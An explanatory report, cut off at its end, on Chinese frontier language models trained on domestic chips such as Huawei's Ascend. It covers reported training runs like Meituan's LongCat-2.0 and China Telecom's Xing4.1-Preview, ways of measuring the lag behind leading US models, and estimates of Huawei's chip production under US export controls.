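# Forecasting Chinese frontier AI models trained on Chinese chips, and measuring their gap with leading US models

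## What is being compared: chips, training runs and lags in months

Large language models are AI systems that write text, answer questions, solve mathematical problems and produce software. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the strongest ones, which take a great deal of specialised hardware to build. Since 2022 the US government has limited which hardware Chinese companies may buy. Chinese firms have responded by designing their own chips, and a few have begun to train large models on them. News coverage often conflates the gap between the two countries' chips with the gap between their models.

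### Chips and the work they do

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. The US company Nvidia dominates the market, and Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative. A domestic chip is an accelerator designed in China, even if some units contain foreign-made parts. For example, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that Huawei obtained more than two million processor dies for its Ascend 910B from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies.

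An accelerator's usefulness depends on how fast it calculates, how much memory it has and how quickly it can read that memory, and how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Calculation speed is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, per second. Blablová and Rahman give these figures for two Nvidia and two Huawei chips:

| Chip | Trillion FLOP per second (16-bit) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) |
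|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 | 80 or 96 | 3.3 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 192 | 8.0 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B (2022) | 376 | 32 | 1.6 | 392 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2024) | 752 | 128 | 3.2 | 540 |

According to MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that runs its models on both companies' chips, Huawei's newer 950DT has half the memory capacity of Nvidia's newer GB300 but only 13% of its computing speed. How much the slower computing matters depends on the task.

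AI chips are used for pre-training, post-training and inference. In pre-training, a model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. Post-training then adjusts the model further, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the behaviour that leads to success is strengthened. Inference is running the finished model for users.

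Pre-training is mostly arithmetic, and a common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations per parameter per token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. The research group Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which by the rule of thumb corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens. If a third of each chip's peak speed goes into the model's own calculations (a share called model FLOPs utilization), the run would take about 27 days on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs and about nine days on the same number of B200s. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the US company xAI, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same Huawei cluster nearly eight years.

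A developer with slower chips can use more of them, but then needs a better network to connect them. Thousands of chips share one training run, and they have to exchange results after every small step before any of them can continue. Adding chips adds traffic, and slow links leave the chips idle. Blablová and Rahman also note that large clusters of Huawei chips have historically had poor utilization, so the assumed utilization of one third may be too high for them.

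Inference usually depends more on memory than on arithmetic. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory but does only about two operations with each. An Ascend 910C can perform some 235 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so with a single user its arithmetic units would be almost idle. Serving many users together lets the chip use each read of the parameters for all of them, but every conversation also takes up memory, and capacity becomes the limit. (Long prompts are an exception, since a chip can process all of a prompt's tokens at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic.) So a chip with modest arithmetic and decent memory can be reasonable for inference even if it is a poor choice for pre-training. According to Blablová and Rahman, many Chinese teams have therefore used Ascend chips for inference and scarce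 Nvidia chips for large training runs.

Reinforcement learning blurs the division between training and inference, because the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts, which is inference. MiniMax spent the equivalent of 20% of its pre-training compute on reinforcement learning for its newest model, M4. "Trained on Chinese chips" can therefore mean a full run from the first token or post-training alone. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported that Huawei chips were used to refine a DeepSeek model while Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general.

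### Why China builds its own accelerators

Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it extended the rules to Chinese companies' use of US chips in data centres abroad. Nvidia responded to the early rules with weaker chips, the H800 and H20, that stayed under the legal thresholds. Other controls cover chipmaking machines, especially advanced lithography equipment, which comes almost exclusively from the Dutch firm ASML. Without this equipment, China's main contract manufacturer, SMIC, gets fewer working chips from each wafer. Blablová and Rahman cite yields below 50%, against 90% at TSMC for the same class of process. TSMC is not allowed to make advanced chips for mainland Chinese companies. In December 2024 the US also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that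 sits beside the processor in a modern accelerator. MiniMax names HBM capacity as a primary constraint on its work in 2026.

The controls are only part of the explanation. The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan identified hardware as a weak point, and the government has since subsidised chipmakers and urged companies to buy from them. Developers have been less keen to use Chinese chips. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, dates from 2007, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019 and has a reputation for bugs, crashes and thin documentation. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they could get them, for at least the next few years.

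### Three groups of models

Because of that preference, a comparison of Chinese and American AI needs three groups: the leading US models, the leading Chinese models trained on any hardware, and the Chinese models trained on Chinese chips.

At the start of December 2026, the leading US models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an index with a maximum of 100. The company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the Anthropic model the highest score, 65, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model, an impressive improvement but overrated.

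The strongest Chinese models include M4, which MiniMax released in December, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Both score 47 on the same index (IT之家, *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中*, 2026). Other current flagships are Z.ai's GLM-5.4, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September (Peng, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*, 2026).

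Chinese developers have trained most of their best models on Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips. As late as June 2026, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, could not name a top Chinese model known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. DeepSeek, a typical case, has used Huawei's Ascend chips mainly to run finished models. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese press report, based on unnamed industry sources, that the company plans to train its next generation on them.

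Some Chinese models are already trained on domestic chips, and these models are getting larger. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, lists China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, and LongCat-2.0 from the delivery company Meituan, trained on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. It also reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has completed pre-training of its Seed-OSS series on domestic chips. Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion per token, while M4 has 2.74 trillion and uses 66 billion.

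M4 is probably best described as "partly domestic". MiniMax describes pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference across several chip platforms, and names Huawei's 950DT among the domestic chips that it says the model makes full use of.

A headline figure such as "China is eight months behind" is based on the best score by any Chinese model, whatever chips its developer used. So is Epoch AI's published average lag of seven months since 2023. Both figures measure how far developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek trail their US counterparts, so Huawei's chips could be several years behind Nvidia's and the headline could still be true. The figures also don't show how a model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips would score. But models trained on Chinese chips are a subset of Chinese models, so the best of them can at most equal the best Chinese model overall. Their lag behind the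 US is therefore at least as long as the headline figure, and how much longer has to be measured.

### From scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. FrontierCode 2.0, from the software company Cognition, has 132 tasks drawn from open-source projects, and graders judge whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change to the code. An attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the benchmark in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%.

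It is hard to say whether 18 points is a lot, because the size of a gap in points depends on the difficulty of the test. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index that month, the gap between the top model and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, or in this case would soon be able to) went from 3 points under the old version to 12 under the new one. A lag in months is easier to interpret and can be compared across tests, but it still depends on which test one picks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model in that comparison, had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, so its lag there was zero. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions, it scored 37% against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

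"Behind" also has two meanings, which the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the level that the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the level that the leader has now. If both sides improve at the same constant speed, the two are equal. An invented example shows what happens when the leader speeds up. Say the leader gains one point a month until month 8 and two points a month from then on, while the follower gains one point a month throughout:

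| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 108 | 100 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 12 | 116 | 104 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 16 | 124 | 108 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 24 | 140 | 116 | 12 months | 24 months |

In month 12 the follower scores 104, which the leader scored in month 4, so the backward-looking lag is eight months. The forward-looking lag is twelve months, because the follower gains one point a month and needs 12 more points to reach the leader's current 116. The leader covered those 12 points in eight months because it was already speeding up. If the follower also began gaining two points a month, its forward-looking lag would drop to six months.

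The leader doubled its speed in month 8, but the backward-looking lag in the fourth column did not change until after month 16. A backward-looking lag is the forward-looking lag from an earlier month, measured once the follower has caught up. For example, the eight months measured in month 12 are the time the follower took to match what the leader had achieved in month 4. Most published figures are backward-looking because they need only past data, but they can be slow to reflect a change in the leader's pace. A forward-looking lag would reflect the change at once, but it is a forecast and depends on assumptions about the follower's future chips, staff and methods.

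### Reading a lag when releases come in jumps

In practice, a country's best score jumps when one of its developers releases a better model, then stays flat for weeks or months. During that time the follower's backward-looking lag grows by a day every day, because its best score stays the same as the date advances. A country that is six months behind on the day of a release, and waits four months for its next one, will be ten months behind just before that next release. Two analysts using the same scores can therefore publish quite different lags if they measure on different dates.

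A Chinese model's score rarely matches a US model's exactly, so the simplest way to estimate the lag is to find the US models that scored just below and just above it. Because the lag is measured against the US frontier, only models that set a new US best score when they came out count. For example, the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released on 25 July 2025, scores 145.3 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a single scale fitted to many benchmarks. The nearest such US models on either side are a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.0, and OpenAI's o3, at 146.8. Epoch AI dates those versions to 9 and 16 April, which puts the Chinese model between 3.3 and 3.5 months behind.

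That figure is less precise than it looks. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the Qwen model runs from 141.9 to 148.4, and at the top of that range it would have beaten Grok 4, which xAI had released only 16 days before. The choice of date matters just as much. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, four months before customers could use it, and counting from the announcement more than doubles the lag, to about seven months. Similarly, Scaling01 mentions that in 2026 Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview about six weeks before its launch. Lags based on release dates compare what the public can use, and they miss models that developers in either country have not released.

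The alternative is to fit a trend line to each country's best scores over time and measure the time between the dates at which the two lines reach the same score. This uses every frontier release instead of two or three, so one lucky or unlucky model matters less, and it shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking. However, the result depends on the shape of curve the analyst chooses, and the fit hides a real break in the trend until several more models confirm it. For Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship of July 2026, scaling01 got a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months from the neighbouring models and 6.1 months from the trend lines, presumably because K3 landed somewhat above the earlier Chinese trend. Scaling01 prefers the trend lines. That seems right for a forecast, which needs a rate of progress as well as a current level, but comparing neighbouring models is better for measuring how far behind a particular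 model was at release.

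## Reports of training runs on Chinese chips

Public knowledge about training on Chinese chips comes mostly from the companies that did the training or made the chips. Outsiders cannot inspect the clusters, so they have to check each report against other reports and against the specifications of the hardware. They also have to work out which stages of training the chips handled. The main reports about large language models are these:

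| Model | Total parameters | Year | Chips | Stages on Chinese chips | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion | 2025 | About 6,000 Ascend | All | Huawei |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 2026 | About 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training, by an outside team | Shenzhen government |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 2026 | More than 50,000 of an unnamed make | All | Meituan |
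| Xing4.1-Preview | 285 billion | 2026 | 8,192 Ascend 910C | All | China Telecom |

Chinese developers have also trained image generators on domestic chips. Shen's June 2026 survey of models trained on local hardware includes GLM-Image, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Another image generator, JuZhou 1.0, was trained on 224 accelerators from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon, according to the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026). That cluster had about 0.3% of the peak speed of 50,000 Ascend 910Bs. Even at this small scale, the developers needed Hygon's engineers to help patch the software, and traffic between machines slowed training.

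### Huawei's own run

Huawei designs the Ascend chips and writes their software, so its own training runs are probably close to the best case for training on them. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei Pangu Team, 2025) describes training a mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The team's baseline setup, on about 4,000 chips, had a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of only 18.9%. The team raised MFU to 30.0%, and each chip's throughput rose from about 150 to about 240 tokens per second.

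Much of the gain came from reducing the time that data transfers held up calculation. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model sit on different chips, so every token has to be sent to its experts and back. The usual method treats all links alike, although links inside a server are much faster than links between servers. The Pangu Team split the exchange into one step between servers and another inside them, and scheduled both to overlap with calculation. It also moved experts between chips when some were getting more tokens than others.

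The team also designed the model to suit the chip. It wrote a simulator of the Ascend 910B, used it to compare about 10,000 possible model shapes, and trained the best one. The simulator slightly underestimated training time, predicting 15.5 seconds for a step that took 17.2.

An MFU of 30% is respectable, but it presumably excludes time lost to breakdowns. The cluster was also small. At the reported 1.46 million tokens per second, it would take about nine months to process 35 trillion tokens, a typical amount for training a large model in 2026. To finish in a month or two, a developer would need to keep tens of thousands of these chips working together.

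### DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend platform. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the analyst Cunningham (2026) considered which part this might have been, drawing partly on a leaked transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Liang reportedly told them that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham estimates that this many could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of its post-training, but no public evidence establishes that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

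On paper, DeepSeek could have trained V4 Pro on Ascend chips. The model uses about 49 billion parameters per token. If DeepSeek trained it on 35 trillion tokens, the six-operations rule of thumb gives about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sixteen thousand Ascend 910Cs would need about eight weeks for that, at an MFU of 30% and making progress 60% of the time. But Cunningham thinks the company still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs, and its most visible Ascend work is on inference. Chu (2026) reported in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve models on these chips.

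In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a local project team, two research institutions and Huawei had post-trained all of V4 Pro's parameters on Ascend 910Cs, according to IT之家. The group could work on the model without DeepSeek because V4 Pro is open-weight. The government also said the cluster had 1,000 chips, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026).

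Adjusting every parameter is harder than the common method of training a small add-on, because the chips have to store working data for each parameter they adjust. This is often about 16 bytes per parameter, so 1.6 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 200 Ascend 910Cs before the calculation begins. The team reported an MFU above 30%. However, IT之家's account doesn't give test scores or the amount of training data, so the run may have been short and the model may not have improved.

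The claims about GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026, are less well supported. Some press reports said Z.ai trained the whole model on 100,000 Ascend chips. But Shen wrote four months later that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips, which suggests the claim was not an established fact. GLM-5 does not belong on a list of models trained on Chinese chips until Z.ai confirms the hardware.

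### LongCat-2.0

Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026, less than two weeks after Shen's article. Meituan says it did the full training run on a cluster of more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, which is a much bigger claim than the others. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses between 33 and 56 billion of them for each token, with an average of 48 billion. The number varies because easy tokens such as punctuation partly go to "experts" that do no calculation. Meituan trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens.

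According to Meituan, the run needed no rollbacks and had no irrecoverable loss spikes. A rollback is a return to an earlier saved copy of the model after training goes wrong, and a loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's prediction error. The hardware did not necessarily run smoothly, though. *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's engineering notes by the browser company Tabbit, also mentions that the failure rate was cut by more than 70%. Meituan's engineers built systems to detect flipped bits in memory and to steer traffic around broken links, which they would not have needed on a trouble-free cluster.

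Memory was the main bottleneck. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* reported that, according to Meituan, each chip had substantially less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. During training, a cluster has to store every parameter, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and the running records of the optimiser, the algorithm that makes the adjustments. At 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, LongCat-2.0 would need 19 to 26 terabytes for these, enough to fill 300 to 400 chips with 64 GB each. The intermediate results of the calculation take up additional memory.

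Meituan therefore divided the work in six ways at once. Different chips held different experts, layers and slices of the large matrices. Chips also split up long texts, and groups of chips worked on separate batches of data. Meituan added the sixth division, which spread out a table of 135 billion parameters. The table represents recurring short sequences of tokens, and it takes up a lot of memory but needs little arithmetic.

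Other measures saved memory on each chip. Groups of chips split one set of optimiser states among them. The chips also discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later, and moved data to the host computer when memory ran out. Recalculating takes extra computing power, which these chips are also short of, so the small memory probably made the run slower as well as more complicated.

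To limit the delays from dividing the work, Meituan grouped its machines into "superpods" of up to 48, with fast links inside each superpod and a slower network between them. Meituan says this layout increased pre-training throughput by about 30%.

#### Which chip Meituan used

Meituan has not named the chip. Its English model card, *LongCat-2.0*, refers only to "AI ASIC superpods" and "alternative hardware platforms". Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that when Meituan published the model's weights on 6 July, Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX all confirmed that their chips could run it, so those confirmations don't identify the chip either.

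Tabbit notes that Meituan acknowledged HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips, which suggests that Huawei made the chips. Cunningham infers the chip model from its memory. The Ascend 910C has 128 GB and the newer 950 series has at least 112 GB, so a chip with less than 80 GB looks like the 64 GB version of the older Ascend 910B or a comparable chip from another company.

Others argue that the model was trained on 910Cs. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, by xyzlabs, traces this view to a network speed of 200 gigabits per second and 64 GB of memory per die (a 910C has two dies in one package). But the 910B has the same network speed and memory, according to the vendor figures in *昇腾 910B* on the specification site EvoKernel, so these details fit both chips.

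The size of Meituan's superpods may be a better clue, and it fits the 910C. The largest have 48 machines, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, whereas EvoKernel lists fast links between only eight 910Bs. If Meituan counted each die as one accelerator, the 910C would fit the memory clue too, and the 50,000 accelerators would be about 25,000 chips. Whether the accelerators were 910Bs or 910C dies makes little difference to the arithmetic below, because the two are about equally fast.

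SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that TSMC made the vast majority of both chips and that Samsung supplied high-bandwidth memory for them. LongCat-2.0 is therefore much stronger evidence about Chinese chip design and software than about whether Chinese factories could supply the next cluster.

### Checking the arithmetic

A made-up training run would probably contain numbers that don't fit together, so Cunningham checked whether Meituan's do. The first step is the total amount of arithmetic:

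6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Only the active parameters count here. With all 1.6 trillion active for every token, the run would have needed 33 times as much.

The next step is the amount that one chip can do in a day. Cunningham doesn't state the peak speed behind the estimate, but EvoKernel lists 320 trillion FLOP per second for the 910B. Cunningham takes the MFU from Huawei's Pangu run, 30%. With 86,400 seconds in a day, this gives:

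320 trillion × 0.30 × 86,400 ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip per day

Dividing the first result by the second gives about 1.2 million accelerator-days, or 24 days on 50,000 chips. That would be a run without any interruptions. In practice a cluster loses time to failures and restarts, and Cunningham assumes that it makes progress between 40% and 75% of the time. The table shows the results for the peak speed above and for the higher figure of 376 trillion, which Blablová and Rahman give for the same chip:

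| Share of time making progress | At 320 trillion FLOP per second | At 376 trillion FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 million accelerator-days (24 days) | 1.0 million (21 days) |
| 75% | 1.6 million (32 days) | 1.4 million (28 days) |
| 60% | 2.0 million (41 days) | 1.7 million (34 days) |
| 40% | 3.0 million (61 days) | 2.6 million (52 days) |

Cunningham's main estimate, 1.7 million accelerator-days or about 33 days, is well within this range. Tabbit's summary of the engineering notes gives the run's length as "more than a month", which is also consistent with the range.

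The Pangu run allows a second check that needs neither a peak speed nor an MFU. Huawei's chips processed about 240 tokens per second each, or 21 million per day. At that rate, 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 million accelerator-days. This matches Cunningham's figure partly by coincidence, because Pangu Ultra MoE uses only about 39 billion parameters per token, while LongCat uses 48 billion. Adjusting for that difference raises the estimate to about 2.1 million, still without any interruptions. The rule of thumb gives a lower figure because it leaves out attention (the calculations that relate each token to earlier ones) and the work of routing tokens to experts. The real total was therefore probably somewhat more than 1.7 million accelerator-days, perhaps two to three million, which would take 40 to 60 days on 50,000 chips.

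The same arithmetic shows that Meituan's first model card was wrong to put the run at millions of accelerator-*hours*. Even with nine million hours, each chip would have had to average 311 trillion useful operations per second, or 97% of the 910B's peak, and a cluster of 50,000 chips would have used up those hours in 7.5 days. Meituan later changed the unit to accelerator-days, which fits because a month on 50,000 chips is 1.5 million accelerator-days, or 36 million accelerator-hours.

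Meituan has not published its MFU, its failure rate or the time it lost to restarts. xyzlabs credits the run with an MFU above 30% and a 14% gain in the efficiency of key operations. But Shenzhen had announced the same figures for the post-training of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so somebody has probably mixed up the two projects.

The published numbers give a rough ceiling on MFU. If Meituan used more than 50,000 chips as fast as the 910B for more than a month, the 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP were at most 24% of what those chips could have done. That 24% reflects both imperfect utilization and interruptions, so if interruptions were rare, the MFU must have been below Huawei's 30%. They may well have been rare, since Meituan reported 98.48% availability for its previous model, LongCat-Flash, according to BestHub's *How LongCat‑Flash Achieves Record Speed and Efficiency for a 560B MoE Model*.

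All this makes Meituan's account believable but doesn't prove it. Cunningham also calls the account feasible and internally consistent. Someone who knew the rule of thumb could invent numbers that fit it, although the detail of the engineering notes makes that hard to believe. Anyone can use the weights to count the parameters and test the model, but the weights don't show which chips it was trained on.

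### China Telecom's more detailed account

In November 2026 China Telecom published *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a 32-page technical report on Xing4.1-Preview that names the chip and measures the effect of individual changes. The training run was smaller than Meituan's run for LongCat-2.0. Xing4.1-Preview uses 17 billion parameters per token, so training it on the same amount of data would take about a third as much computation.

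The engineers started from a weakness of the Ascend 910C, which is fast at multiplying large matrices but slower at simpler operations and at moving data. They compared a 60-layer model with a 45-layer model that had wider experts. The wider model gave the chips larger matrices to multiply and less of the other work, and it trained about 10% faster, according to *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

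Dropping pipeline parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a few layers and waits for the group before it, also made training 16.1% faster. Instead, each superpod held a complete copy of the model, with the parameters spread over its chips, and exchanged only updates with the other superpods. Reserving host processor cores for particular tasks added another 5% to 10%.

The team went further in a livestream, saying it had raised the training efficiency of its 910Cs from 60% to 93% of that of Nvidia hardware with the same nominal computing power. The comparison apparently corrects for the 910C's lower peak speed, so it does not mean that one 910C does 93% of the work of one current Nvidia chip. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 delivers eight to ten times the training throughput of a 910C. The team published no method for the livestream figure, so the measurements in the technical report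 deserve more weight.

The team was also unusually open about its problems. It is now training a model with about a trillion parameters on Ascend chips, and at one point this model had a lower prediction error than Xing4.1-Preview but did worse on tests. A small mismatch between the training and inference calculations caused the problem. The engineers had been able to tolerate the mismatch at 285 billion parameters, but for the larger model they had to go through the network layer by layer until the two calculations agreed to within 8 parts in 100 million. Some data that had been harmless in the smaller run also disturbed the larger one. The team said it had to reproduce every step itself because nearly all published experience with large-scale training comes from Nvidia's software. A successful run on Chinese chips is therefore only moderate evidence that the same developer can complete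 one several times larger.

### What the companies leave out

A credible report can establish that a company completed a training run of a given size. Meituan and China Telecom have shown that a large language model can be fully pre-trained on Chinese-designed chips.

The reports give much less information about cost. Meituan has published no price for the run, and the total expense also includes earlier experiments with smaller models, designs and data, as well as post-training. Cunningham estimates that the final run may be a fifth or less of a project's total computing. For LongCat-2.0, a fifth would imply a total of at least 8.5 million accelerator-days, equivalent to running 50,000 chips for nearly six months. Some of the smaller experiments may have run on Nvidia chips, since Meituan's claim covers only "the full training run" and deployment.

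The largest gap in the record is failed runs, which companies have little reason to announce. In the best-known case, the Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the report, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful run, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

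Nobody outside these companies knows how many similar attempts there have been, so the four runs in the table could be most of the serious attempts or a small minority. The success rate matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to commit a flagship model to Chinese chips. DeepSeek's reported plan to train V5 on Ascend is therefore interesting, because it would be the company's second try after a failure, and the company could still choose Nvidia chips.

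## Estimates of how much computing power Chinese chips supply

The number of other developers that could assemble a cluster like Meituan's depends on how many chips Chinese companies can make. Huawei, the largest of these companies, does not publish full production figures, so analysts estimate the supply of computing power by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each.

The scarcest component limits how many accelerators a company can make. Each accelerator needs memory and logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and a packaging plant has to join them. A company with enough logic dies for five million accelerators but enough memory for only one million can finish at most one million, and fewer if some packages fail. An accelerator's performance depends mainly on how densely the factory can pack transistors and how much silicon fits in one package.

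To add up the computing power of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI published a detailed model of Huawei's production in 2026. It sorts the year's chips by the source of their memory, because memory is what Huawei lacks most. The last two columns below reproduce the conversion:

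| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
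| All | | 1.5 million | 0.58 | 867,000 |

Both versions of the 950 peak at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the H100's speed. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's own total is 880,000. The small difference probably comes from the 910C, whose published speeds range from 752 to 800 trillion FLOP per second.

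Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia would therefore make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip would be nearly seven times as fast. Together, Nvidia's chips would supply about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei's. Huawei's total would be 3.8% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

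Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is estimated to supply less computing power than its predecessor, the 910C. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because it now depends on SMIC, whose process leaves more defects, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. At a defect rate that leaves 70% of Huawei's small phone chips working, about 18% of the 910C's dies and 35% of the 950's would work.

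### Why memory is the limit

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad before the US controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them and that a fifth of its packages fail. A 910B takes four of these stacks and a 910C takes eight, so the stockpile at the start of 2026 works out as follows:

13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks for Huawei

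(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks already used

(10.4 million − 7.6 million) ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 more Ascend 910Cs

Smuggled memory accounts for the other 150,000 of the 910Cs in the table. Epoch AI inferred the amount from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls this part of the estimate highly speculative. The stockpile figure is also uncertain, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. The stockpile would be enough for 150,000 chips if Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, and for 410,000 if it got 90%.

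Chinese HBM comes almost entirely from CXMT, the country's leading memory manufacturer, with a little from a smaller company, XMC. At the end of 2025, CXMT was starting production of only about 5,000 HBM wafers a month. Huawei makes two versions of its 950 chip because HBM is scarce. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant mainly for processing prompts. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which it designed for training and for generating answers.

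Logic dies are much less scarce. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC's advanced lines could process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer holds roughly 140 dies the size of the 950's. If 35% of dies work and a fifth of packages fail, making all the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 4,500 wafers a month, or 8% of the 2026 capacity. Patel and colleagues also think that Huawei is building its own factories, which together could outproduce SMIC.

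By one estimate, Huawei could make more than five million 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory to match the available logic dies. Even this optimistic case for Chinese fabrication would amount to only about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, or a sixth of Nvidia's output.

### Which inputs drive the disagreement

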